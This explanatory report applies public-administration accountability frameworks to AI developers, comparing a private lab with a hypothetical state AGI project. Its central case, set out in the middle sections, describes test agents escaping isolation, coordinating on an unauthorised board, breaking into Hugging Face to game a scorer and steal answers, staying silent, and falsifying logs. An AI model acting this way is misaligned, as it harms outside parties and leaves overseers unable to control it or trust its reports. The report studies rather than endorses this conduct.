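# Public accountability frameworks applied to AI developers: a state AGI project and a private lab compared

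## What it means to hold an AI developer to account

Accountability, in the study of government, is a relation in which one party has to explain its conduct to another that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A minister answers to parliament for a failed programme, and a doctor answers to a disciplinary tribunal for a medical error. Scholars of public administration developed the concept for government bodies and their officials. It is now also relevant to the organisations that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States these are companies, and their decisions affect many people who never bought anything from them. Some American politicians want the government to own part of these companies, and commentators have begun to discuss outright nationalisation. Comparing a company with a government project requires a definition strict enough to show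 when accountability is absent.

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made landholders declare what they held, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. Subjects answered to their sovereign, but in modern use people in authority answer to citizens. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens retells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He complains that people now use the term for fairness, efficiency, openness and good government in general, so that it resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposes a narrower meaning.

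### Bovens's seven elements

Bovens calls the party that owes the account the actor and the party that receives it the forum. He counts a relation between them as accountability when it has all of these elements:

1. an actor and a forum that stand in some relation to each other;
2. an obligation on the actor;
3. explanation and justification, as opposed to publicity;
4. the actor's own conduct as the subject;
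5. an opportunity for the forum to ask questions;
6. an opportunity for the forum to pass judgement;
7. the possibility of consequences for the actor.

Some of these are looser than they look. The obligation may be formal, as when a court summons an official, but it may also be informal, and an actor can even impose it on itself by agreeing to a voluntary audit. The forum may be a single journalist as well as a court or an audit office. (Bovens sorts forums into five types: political, legal, administrative, professional and social.)

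Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the seventh element, possible consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because an actor that faces no possible consequences is only handing over information and commits itself to nothing. He avoids the word "sanction", though, because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone, and because a forum may also reward good conduct. The forum also need not impose the consequence itself. Audit offices, for example, expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same idea to AI and states more bluntly that there is no accountability without sanctions. Kun also records the political scientist Staffan Lindberg's narrower view that the concept includes only the sanction for failing to answer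 properly. Even that minimum would matter a good deal for AI companies, because they hold most of the evidence about what happens inside them.

Bovens's definition can apply to a company, although he wrote about officials and organisations that exercise public authority, because none of its seven elements requires the actor to hold public office. Officials owe the public an account because they hold power on behalf of voters, whereas a company owes one only if a statute, a contract or its own promise creates the duty. It also matters who the actor is, because Kun often treats the AI system as the agent whose actions need explaining, with some responsible party answering for it. A forum can get a full explanation of why a model did something while learning little about why the company let it run.

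### Transparency, responsiveness, consultation and control

Four neighbouring ideas are often mistaken for accountability. One is transparency, which gives outsiders information. On 26 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a report on how AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The report ran to 37 pages, according to Fortune (2026), and anyone could read it. But publication gave no reader a right to question OpenAI about it, and no particular body was in place to judge whether the explanation was adequate. Bovens treats such openness as a precondition of accountability, because a forum needs information to work with, but someone still has to scrutinise that information.

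A company can also respond to public concern without answering to anyone. After the break-in, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause delayed the company's work and cost it money. But OpenAI decided how long the pause would last, and no forum could rule that two weeks was too short.

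Consultation differs from accountability in that it happens before a decision, while an account is mostly given afterwards. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day procedure through which AI companies can give federal officials access to new models before release. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, executives reportedly believe that officials now also expect continuous consultation around major launches. Officials can offer advice in such talks, but the company does not have to justify afterwards what it did with that advice. Bovens concedes that the line is thin in practice, because a parliamentary committee may make a minister defend a position before a negotiation and force a change if the defence is weak. A review before release would come close to accountability if officials had that sort of power.

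Control is the power to direct conduct, including by giving orders. In 2026 the US government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, because officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and did not justify the restriction. The government gave no evidence or specifics, and, as The Cairo Review points out, no settled mechanism existed for resolving the disagreement. The state therefore directed the company's conduct, but neither side had to justify itself to a forum. Public ownership would likewise let officials give orders, but it would make AI development accountable only if someone could demand an explanation from those officials.

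### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online platform where people publish AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions on computers without a person directing each step. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards it applies to its products to see the models' full ability. It meant to keep most of the agents apart from one another and off the internet, but the agents got round both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems to get a better result on the test.

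Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an internal alert on 19 July prompted an investigation, staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company told the public the next day. In that first notice, OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee. Other AI executives pressed for details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a meeting with journalists on 23 July and said that the company was still investigating.

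OpenAI then let in two outside groups, METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and their secondary aim to steal the answers. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company went beyond the task. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries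 from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

The researchers also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their own commands. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but they could not rule out having missed more elaborate cases. Any forum that relies on such records will have to check them first.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have occurred. It admitted that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, six weeks before the break-in. It also admitted that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July had not grasped what this meant. It promised stricter isolation of its tests, closer monitoring, and clearer rules on who can stop a run.

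### Whether OpenAI gave METR an account

Of OpenAI's disclosures, the material it gave METR and Redwood came closest to an account, because identifiable outsiders received it and could ask about it. The parties settled the terms on 29 July, with seven questions to examine: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and kept the right to redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the engagement.

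| Element | Between OpenAI and the investigators | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | OpenAI dealt with two named outside organisations | Yes |
| Obligation | OpenAI invited them and agreed to terms; no law made it do so | Self-imposed only |
| Explanation and justification | OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, and nine of its researchers answered questions; it did not have to defend its decisions | Explanation only |
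| Own conduct | The seven questions concerned the models far more than the company | Barely |
| Questions | The investigators could ask for more data, and twice returned to examine it | Yes, within the agreed scope |
| Judgement | They published conclusions about the agents, and none about OpenAI's safeguards or response | In part |
| Consequences | They could impose none | No |

The inquiry could still count as accountability even though it was voluntary, because Bovens accepts voluntary audits. From 29 July OpenAI was publicly committed to letting the two groups publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. This was an obligation of a sort, since backing out would have embarrassed the company. But Bovens also excludes cases in which an actor is free to give whatever account it likes, and OpenAI had much of that freedom. A 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large AI developers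 to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, but an official of the state's emergency services office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records, with little result. Two writers from the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Common Dreams, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. Lindberg's minimal test requires that refusing to answer have some adverse consequence, and OpenAI faced little beyond bad publicity.

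The fourth element is a more serious gap. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. That human decision fell within the period OpenAI had chosen for the inquiry, and a forum that wanted an account of the company's conduct would have started there. The investigators could not assess it because they had agreed to leave aside the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about organisational failures, and that what OpenAI knew and when was still an open question. Jackson and Ford (2026),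 in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, called the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

The investigators had a real right to ask questions, and OpenAI honoured it. When they complained that their first set of transcripts was incomplete, the company supplied a much larger one. They took no payment, and they regard the exercise as an excellent precedent. But they depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the tools to analyse it. The transcripts were so long that AI agents had to do much of the analysis. These agents ran largely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, and OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free computing credits for the work.

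METR could in principle have brought about consequences by working like an audit office, whose findings other bodies act on. Mission Local reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack. But that office has its own powers, and OpenAI's arrangement with METR gave it no part in the inquiry. Within the arrangement, it was the investigators who had something to lose. Wijk and colleagues wrote that METR's work relies on good relations with AI companies, and that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

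OpenAI gave METR evidence about its models without having to explain its own conduct. That evidence is valuable, and a court or legislature may still use it, but to hold OpenAI to account, a forum with the power to demand answers would have had to ask different questions.

### The two developers

The private lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. "Private" means that the government does not own it; some of these companies have shareholders on the stock market. In late 2026 such a company largely decides for itself what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report some incidents, but giving the federal government access to models before release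 remains formally voluntary. The company competes with other labs and may also work closely with the government. Anthropic, for example, had put its model Claude into classified government systems before it quarrelled with the Pentagon over how the military could use it.

The state project is a hypothetical government effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. No such project exists, so claims about how one would answer for its conduct must be inferred from present law and comparable state programmes, whereas claims about the private lab can rest on observation. The comparison assumes four things about the project. It is federal, which places it under the president and Congress. It is the only one of its kind in the country, so nobody can compare its safety record with that of an American rival. Most of its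 work is classified, so a forum needs security clearance to ask informed questions. Contractors do part of the work, quite possibly the same companies and engineers that run the private labs today. A civilian project that published its research, or several competing projects, would need a separate analysis.

Many degrees of state control lie between a private lab and a state project. The mildest is a duty to report, such as the one President Biden's 2023 executive order placed on developers of powerful models. The Cairo Review outlines the steps that could follow. The government could require permission for certain training runs and releases, then classify development and claim priority over computing hardware, and finally take ownership. A company could lose most of its freedom of action while its shareholders kept every share. According to the same analysis, the United States is some distance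 from formal nationalisation and more likely to end up with something closer to the defence industry, where private owners work under heavy government direction. This report therefore uses the state project for comparison, without predicting that there will be one.

In 2026 the choice among these arrangements became a matter of ordinary politics. Early in the year the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At issue was whether a company or the state should set such limits. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that on 5 June President Trump told reporters he was open to a public "partnership" in the AI companies. This put him on the same side as Senator Bernie Sanders, the left's best-known advocate of public stakes. Opposition came quickly. In R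 Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argued that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management, and that Americans should reject this one too. The break-in at Hugging Face followed a month later. By 3 September Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had joined other lawmakers in calling for the leading companies to slow down.

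## Choosing a typology and naming who answers for what

Lindberg (2009), in *Accountability*, counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of the term in the literature, and thought that scholars might soon abandon it for more precise ones. Three typologies are useful for AI developers, although scholars made them for European institutions, NASA and world politics. They often give the same event different names. A release that OpenAI delayed in the summer of 2026 is a good test, because one could plausibly call the delay legal accountability, political accountability, or no kind of accountability at all.

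### A release delayed at the government's request

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable, in late June 2026. It had already shown federal officials its plans and the models' abilities, and at their request it gave access at first only to a small group of partners. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described a tighter arrangement to staff, in which the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to an account in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

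In *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, Stan (2026) put the number of partners at about 20 and called the arrangement the first of its kind for an American frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that vets advanced AI systems, ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the center's questions. The department then cleared a wide release for 9 July, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. Altman said OpenAI had made "many" changes to its models after talks with the government, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts New Model Following Input From US Government* (2026).

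Most of Bovens's seven elements are present here. OpenAI had already trained and tested the models, so its experts had past conduct to explain. The center could ask questions and form a judgement, and the department could hold up the release. Bovens counts a veto over the actor's decisions as a possible consequence. The obligation is harder to find because review before release was formally voluntary. OpenAI also made clear that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

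### Bovens's four questions

Bovens classifies an accountability relation by asking to whom the actor answers, who the actor is, what conduct the account concerns, and why the actor gives it. The best-known part of the scheme is the answer to "to whom", which has five types of forum:

- Political forums are voters, their representatives and the ministers or presidents above an official. Power passes down this chain of delegation and accounts run back up it, so that everyone between the voter and the lowest official is both an actor and a forum.
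- Legal forums are courts. Bovens thinks this the least ambiguous type, because courts apply detailed standards from statute or precedent.
- Administrative forums are auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen and supervisory authorities. They scrutinise an organisation regularly, from outside, and often under a specific statute.
- Professional forums are associations and disciplinary tribunals that enforce a code of practice through review by peers.
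- Social forums are interest groups, clients and the public at large. Bovens doubts that all of these relations are full accountability, since the groups often have no means of passing judgement or imposing consequences.

Bovens also counts the media as an informal political forum. In a company's case, journalists fit better among the social forums, because voters cannot remove a company.

Forums of different types want different information and judge it by different criteria. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. OpenAI faced it with GPT-5.6, because the delay that satisfied federal officials inconvenienced customers who were waiting for the model. An organisation can therefore be judged well by one forum and badly by another for the same conduct.

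Accountability can be financial, procedural or product accountability, depending on what the account concerns. An auditor may ask whether a lab spent money properly, whether it followed its own testing procedure, or whether the resulting model is safe, and a good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Accountability can also be classified by who the actor is, which gives four strategies for finding someone to hold responsible. These strategies matter a good deal for AI companies and are discussed again below.

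Bovens distinguishes three kinds of obligation that lead an actor to give an account. The obligation is vertical when the forum has formal power over the actor, as a minister has over a department or a court over a defendant. It is horizontal when the actor answers more or less voluntarily, as an agency does to the general public. An agency's obligation to an audit office is diagonal, between the other two, because the office usually cannot compel the agency but reports to a minister or parliament that can.

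The four answers are independent, so a full classification needs all of them. In Bovens's example, the president of the European Commission answers to the European Parliament. The forum is political, and the actor is hierarchical because the president answers for the whole Commission. The subject may be financial or procedural. The obligation is vertical because Parliament can force the Commission out with two-thirds of the votes cast.

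Under the same scheme, the GPT-5.6 delay is a case of administrative accountability. OpenAI answered as a company, for both a product and the procedures it had used to test it. The obligation was probably diagonal. No statute let the center compel OpenAI to wait, but the center belongs to a department whose head serves the president, and earlier in the year the government had restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The label "administrative" is doubtful because Bovens has independent bodies in mind, and a center inside the Commerce Department is only as independent as the department's leaders allow. If they made the decision on political grounds and used the tests as a pretext, the real forum was political. Press reports of the clearance don't show whether they did.

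### Romzek and Dubnick's source and degree of control

In *Accountability in the Public Sector*, Romzek and Dubnick (1987) examined the effects of too much accountability on an organisation by studying NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They argued that political and bureaucratic demands had drawn the agency away from its professional standards. In their view, public agencies use accountability systems to manage the expectations of the people around them, and those expectations often conflict.

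They derive four types from two properties of control over an organisation's actions: its source (internal or external) and its degree (high or low). The grid below follows Imperial's lecture notes on public administration, *Accountability*, which also give the relationship behind each type.

| | Source inside the organisation | Source outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of control | Bureaucratic: a superior supervises a subordinate through orders, rules and procedures | Legal: an outsider makes binding rules or holds a contract, and can impose formal sanctions |
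| Low degree of control | Professional: managers who are laypeople defer to the judgement of experts | Political: a representative responds to constituents, including elected officials |

Bovens uses "legal" for accountability to courts, whereas Romzek and Dubnick use it for accountability to any outsider with the power to bind the organisation. In Romzek and Dubnick's scheme, a regulator that can order a recall and a ministry that enforces a contract are both legal forums, even if no court is involved. Bovens would call the regulator administrative. The claim that "AI companies face little legal accountability" may therefore be true under one scheme and false under the other, so readers need to know which one the writer is using.

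Control over GPT-5.6 came from outside OpenAI, so the relation was either legal or political, depending on how tightly the government controlled the release. If officials merely asked and OpenAI complied to stay on good terms with them, the relation was political. If they approved each customer, as Altman reportedly told staff, they had a high degree of control in practice and the relation was close to legal, although no binding rule supported it. OpenAI's own description, that it shared the customers' names with the government, suggests a political relation. The typology has no category for a request that a company may formally refuse but is afraid to.

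Romzek and Dubnick's typology is better at distinguishing delays that look alike from outside. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed another model in September 2026 because its own researchers had raised security concerns. To the extent that the company's leaders deferred to those researchers, this was professional accountability. Bovens would require a body of peers with a code to enforce, and in-house researchers who voice a concern are not yet such a body. In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to strengthen its safeguards. According to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January. Anthropic therefore set the standard and would itself judge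 whether it had been met. If its managers imposed the delay on their own teams, the relation inside the company was bureaucratic, but Anthropic was only announcing the delay to everyone else.

### Grant and Keohane's seven mechanisms

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) lists seven mechanisms that restrain powerful organisations where no common government exists. Each imposes a penalty on whoever misuses power, and the typology explicitly mentions private companies.

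| Mechanism | Who holds whom to account | Cost to the power-wielder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation hold subordinate officials to account | Lost career opportunities | The UN Secretary-General's authority |
| Supervisory | States hold an international organisation and its head to account | Less freedom to act, loss of office | The executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund |
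| Fiscal | Funders hold the agency they fund to account | A restricted budget | States withholding their UN dues |
| Legal | Courts hold officials or agencies to account | Anything from narrower authority to criminal penalties | The International Criminal Court |
| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers hold firms to account | Dearer capital, or none | Capital markets refusing to finance governments in a financial crisis |
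| Peer | Organisations hold similar organisations to account | Weaker ties, and so less support from others | A marine certification body's evaluation of a dispute between Greenpeace and Shell |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public hold an individual or agency to account | Lost prestige and self-esteem | America's standing abroad when it acts alone |

Reputation plays a part in all seven of Grant and Keohane's accountability mechanisms, so they keep the last category, public reputational accountability, for cases in which no other mechanism is available. They think market and reputational pressures restrain companies, especially those with well-known consumer brands. If so, a scandal could do more harm to OpenAI, which millions of people know through ChatGPT, than to a lab that sells only to other businesses.

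None of the seven mechanisms fits the GPT-5.6 delay well. Supervisory accountability comes closest, but Grant and Keohane use the term for states' authority over bodies they created. Legal accountability does not fit because no court took part. The fiscal mechanism would apply if OpenAI had feared losing government contracts, and the market mechanism if it had feared investors' reaction, but there is no evidence of either. The list covers international politics, so it has no separate category for a regulator questioning a domestic company, which is common in national politics.

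A more basic difficulty is that accountability, as Grant and Keohane (2004) insisted in an earlier draft of the article, always operates after the fact. They separate it from checks and balances, which prevent an action by requiring several parties to agree to it. A president's veto is a check, whereas impeachment is a mechanism of accountability. On this view, the department's power to hold up GPT-5.6 was a check. The arrangement may even have been a bargain, since OpenAI wrote that it accepted the limits as the "strongest path to broader availability". Grant and Keohane treat the wish for a mutually beneficial agreement as another constraint on power that is not accountability.

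Grant and Keohane's distinction shows how a check before release can weaken the forum that should judge the decision afterwards, unless another body takes over that role. They argue that voters can judge their representatives partly because voters stand at a distance from them and are not implicated in their decisions. A department that has vetted a model, chosen its first customers and cleared its release no longer has that distance. If the model later causes harm, the officials who know most about it will also have a reason to defend the clearance.

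### Five forums and the market

The three schemes suit different purposes. Bovens's is the best for mapping who can call a developer to account, because an analyst can usually identify the forum from public information. Romzek and Dubnick's is more useful for studying how the demands of those forums affect an organisation, and whether pressure from politicians or managers is displacing engineers' judgement. It requires knowledge of how tight the control is in practice, which outsiders seldom have. Grant and Keohane's helps with organisations that hold power without public office, and it requires the analyst to name what the organisation stands to lose. If nobody can identify such a loss for a company, the company is probably not answering to anyone.

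Bovens's five types of accountability are the natural base for comparing a private lab with a state project, because the comparison mainly needs a map of who answers to whom. He designed them for public institutions, which have no shareholders, so his scheme omits owners and includes customers only among the "stakeholders" of social accountability. But a lab's owners and lenders can refuse it the money it needs for computing power. The scheme therefore needs a sixth type, market accountability, in which an actor answers to owners, lenders and customers who can withdraw their money or business. Bovens leaves room for such additions, since he writes of "at least" five kinds. However, market pressure does not always meet his definition of accountability. A customer who silently cancels a subscription imposes a consequence but neither asks for an explanation nor receives one.

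Most of the other labels can be translated into this typology. Grant and Keohane's peer mechanism is close to professional accountability, and their reputational mechanism is close to social accountability. Fiscal pressure is political accountability when Congress cuts a programme's budget and market accountability when an investor refuses a lab another round of funding. Romzek and Dubnick's bureaucratic accountability and Grant and Keohane's hierarchical mechanism both operate inside the organisation, so they belong under the question of who the actor is.

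Counting the types of accountability each developer faces would not show which developer is more accountable. Lindberg compares subtypes of accountability to religions, because Islam and Christianity differ in kind but neither is more of a religion than the other. A company that answers to customers and the press is not two-thirds as accountable as one that also answers to a court. Findings about one type also don't carry over to the others, so evidence that lawsuits make companies careful would not show that congressional hearings do. Lindberg does allow levels of accountability to be compared if the unit of study changes. A study could treat the developers as the cases and ask how far each has to explain itself and face consequences for a given piece of conduct.

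### Delegated power and affected people

A list of forums does not explain why any of them has a right to an account. Grant and Keohane distinguish two possible reasons. Power-wielders answer to the people who entrusted them with power in the delegation model, and to the people their actions affect in the participation model.

Each model has a strict variant, in which power-wielders carry out instructions, and a looser one, in which they use discretion. The strict variant of delegation is the principal-agent relation, in which an agent should do what the principal would have done. The looser variant is trusteeship, in which an official may defy the wishes of those who appointed her as long as she stays within her powers and serves the purpose of the office. Judges are the clearest example, since they sometimes have a duty to resist the people who appointed them. The strict variant of participation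 is direct democracy. In the looser, populist variant, a leader acts first and the people affected then approve or disapprove of the results. A company that cites its popularity with users as proof of public consent is making a populist argument.

In a national democracy the two models usually give the same answer, because voters both delegate power to the government and live under its decisions. Grant and Keohane use the World Bank as an example of the models giving different answers. Governments founded the Bank and pay for it, and when its chief economist, Joseph Stiglitz, severely antagonised the American government, he had to leave. Under the delegation model, this was proper. But the Bank also speaks of empowering the poor, whose lives its policies affect and who had no say in his departure.

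A private lab is in a similar position. On the delegation model, OpenAI owes its investors an account of how it used the capital they entrusted to it. The public has not delegated to it the power to build AGI, so on this model OpenAI owes the public only what the law requires and what it has promised. On the participation model, it owes an account to anyone its conduct seriously affects. Hugging Face therefore had a claim to an explanation as soon as the agents entered its systems, even though it had entrusted nothing to OpenAI's test.

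The participation model seems better for a company of this kind, because otherwise an organisation could avoid the duty to answer by acquiring its power without asking anybody. Grant and Keohane warn that thinking in terms of delegation leads observers to exaggerate the failings of international organisations, which have visible principals, and to overlook the more serious accountability deficits of states, companies and non-governmental organisations. The same could easily happen in a comparison of AI developers. A state project would have a president, committees of Congress and a budget, and its critics could point to each place where the chain of delegation had failed. A private lab has no such chain to the public, so its critics would have no comparable failures to point to.

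Participation does not settle who may ask the questions. Grant and Keohane note that if being affected were enough, anyone who buys gasoline could claim a right to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. A frontier model may affect people in every country, and no common parliament represents them. A legislature can close this gap for Americans by passing a statute that gives a court or regulator the right to demand an account on behalf of everyone affected. California did a little of this with SB 53. People elsewhere depend on their own governments, and on how much an American company needs their markets.

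A state project would give American voters a claim under both models, at least on paper. They would have delegated the power, through Congress and the president, and they would live with the results. People outside the United States would be as exposed to the project's mistakes as to a company's, and would have delegated power to neither. The choice between agent and trustee would also matter in practice inside the project. Suppose the president ordered a deployment that the project's director thought unsafe. Refusing would be a failure of accountability if she is an agent, but as a trustee she could defend the refusal as faithful to the purpose for which Congress created the project. Whether she would keep her job depends on how the law protects her post.

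### Who answers for a private lab

Research on AI accountability has focused more often on systems than on the organisations behind them. It typically covers who must explain how a model reached a decision and what the person affected can do about it. Kun takes this approach, often putting the AI system in the place of Bovens's actor. When an algorithm has refused someone a loan, that is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out the developer's power to decide what to train, how to test it and when to stop. No forum could have punished the agents in OpenAI's test, and their actions matter here as the conduct of the company that ran them.

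Saying that "OpenAI" must answer doesn't settle which people must. Bovens calls the difficulty of identifying them the problem of many hands. Many people handle a policy, and people who shaped it leave before its faults appear, so an organisation's actions can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". He describes four ways for a forum to deal with this, and the events of June and July 2026 show the limits of each.

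A forum can hold the organisation itself to account. Courts and regulators usually use this corporate strategy because it means they do not have to establish who did what. It was enough in the case of GPT-5.6, where the government wanted changes to a product and did not care which employee made them. It is weaker as a deterrent, since a fine on a company falls on its shareholders and may hardly affect the managers who took the risk.

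Under a hierarchical strategy, the person at the top answers for everyone below. This suits legislators, who want someone to question, and gives leaders a reason to find out what their staff are doing. A chief executive is responsible for how bad news reaches him, so it would be a poor defence to say that nobody had told him about the warning signs that staff at OpenAI noticed in May.

The collective strategy makes every member of an organisation answerable for what the organisation does. Bovens considers this unfair in most large organisations. His example is the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, where the strategy would have treated a statistician who only processed data the same as the director who ordered secret accounts. He accepts it for small bodies that decide together. A lab's board, or a committee such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, may be small enough,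 but a lab's engineering staff is too large.

Under an individual strategy, a forum judges each person by what they contributed. This is the fairest of the four strategies and requires the most evidence. To judge the advice of OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June, a forum would have to know what they could see, what their instructions were, whether they had authority to stop a run, and what had happened to people who stopped one before. Without records of these things, a forum using this strategy tends to blame the most junior person near the accident.

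The conduct an account covers matters as much as who gives the account. OpenAI's case shows how a forum can examine one kind of conduct thoroughly and miss another. The Commerce Department's pre-release review of GPT-5.6 concerned what customers could do with the model, not OpenAI's own use of it. During that review, OpenAI was already running the test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model, and began two days after the public release.

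Training, internal use, release and military use therefore need separate treatment. A company commits most of its resources during training, which is also when outsiders know least. Internal use includes testing and the work that models do for the company's own staff. Release is the most visible stage and gets most of the government's attention. Military use involves two actors who must each answer for their own decisions. Anthropic had to defend the limits it set on the Pentagon's use of its models, and a lab that set no limits would have to defend that choice too, but the armed forces would still answer for what they did with the model. A useful complaint about a lab specifies the people, the conduct and the forum, because a claim like "AI companies are unaccountable" is too vague to be right or wrong. One specific complaint would be that managers who let a test run without some of its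 safeguards should explain this to a regulator.

### Who would answer for a state project

Answers to the same questions can only be provisional for the hypothetical state project, and they depend on the assumption that contractors would do part of its work.

| Conduct | Who answers at a private lab | Who would probably answer in a state project |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The company's leaders, who choose what to train and when to pause | Officials for the aims and the budget, and a contractor for running the work |
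| Internal use | Research teams and staff on call, under rules that managers set | Contractor staff, and the officials who approved the systems they use |
| Release | Executives, after any talks with the government | Officials who decide which agencies receive the model; the public might never receive it |
| Military use | The lab for its terms of supply, and the armed forces for how they use the model | One department for supply and another for use, or a single department for both |

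The hierarchical strategy would be stronger in the state project than at a company. Bovens describes it as the official route in most public organisations, and a department head who had to answer to the president and to Congress could not easily disclaim so important a programme. The corporate strategy might be weaker. When Bovens wrote in 2007, most European countries exempted public bodies from criminal liability, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted it for both central and local government. American law has its own rules on suing the state, but the European pattern suggests that governments are often reluctant to accept the liability they impose on companies.

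Contractors would make it even harder to say who answers for what in a state project. An official can give orders to her own staff, but she directs a contractor's engineers mainly through a contract with their employer. In Romzek and Dubnick's terms, the engineers would have bureaucratic accountability to their managers, and their company would have legal accountability to the government. If the events of 27 June happened in such a project, the contractor's on-call staff might advise that the test could continue. The contractor could later point out that the agency had approved the test's isolation, the agency could reply that the contractor was responsible for monitoring it, and both might be telling the truth. OpenAI set up the test, monitored it and decided whether to stop it, so there was no doubt which organisation was responsible, however hard it was to identify the individual.

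A contract could prevent some of this by stating who may stop a run and who must report an alert. But a forum would have to be able to read the contract, and secrecy would limit that to people with clearance. Fewer people would be able to scrutinise the project than can scrutinise a company whose products anyone can try. Some of them would also be judging the results of their own decision to approve the programme in closed session.

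## Political accountability: voters, Congress and the president

In a government AGI project, the chain of delegation would run from voters to the president and Congress, then to a department head, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and then to the project's director. The table assumes a project inside an existing department and uses the powers that American law gives these forums today. Its entries on what each forum would learn are inferences.

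| Actor | Forum | What the forum would learn | What it could ask | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project director | Department head | Test results, costs and incidents, as the director reports them | Anything, by order | Stop a training run, move money, seek a new director |
| Department head | President | A summary, mostly from briefings | Anything | Overrule or dismiss the department head |
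| President and department | Congress, through its committees | What the executive branch reports in closed session | Testimony and documents from officials, who may resist | Refuse money, change the law, reject nominees, impeach |
| President and members of Congress | Voters | What officials declassify and what leaks | Little, except through journalists and rival candidates | Vote them out |

Voters, Congress and the president can act on weaker grounds than a court can. A judge needs a breach of some legal standard, but a president can dismiss a department head for poor judgement, and Congress can cut a budget because it no longer trusts the people spending it. In confirmation hearings, senators question a nominee who has not yet done anything in the post. Confirmation therefore checks the president's choice, though senators can also extract promises from the nominee and quote them back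 later.

Everyone in the chain of accountability depends on the people they oversee for information. Voters also judge a president on prices, wars and much else in a single vote. A second-term president cannot run again, so voters could punish only the president's party. Secrecy makes each of these problems worse. The best-documented American example is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War.

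### How Congress paid for the atomic bomb

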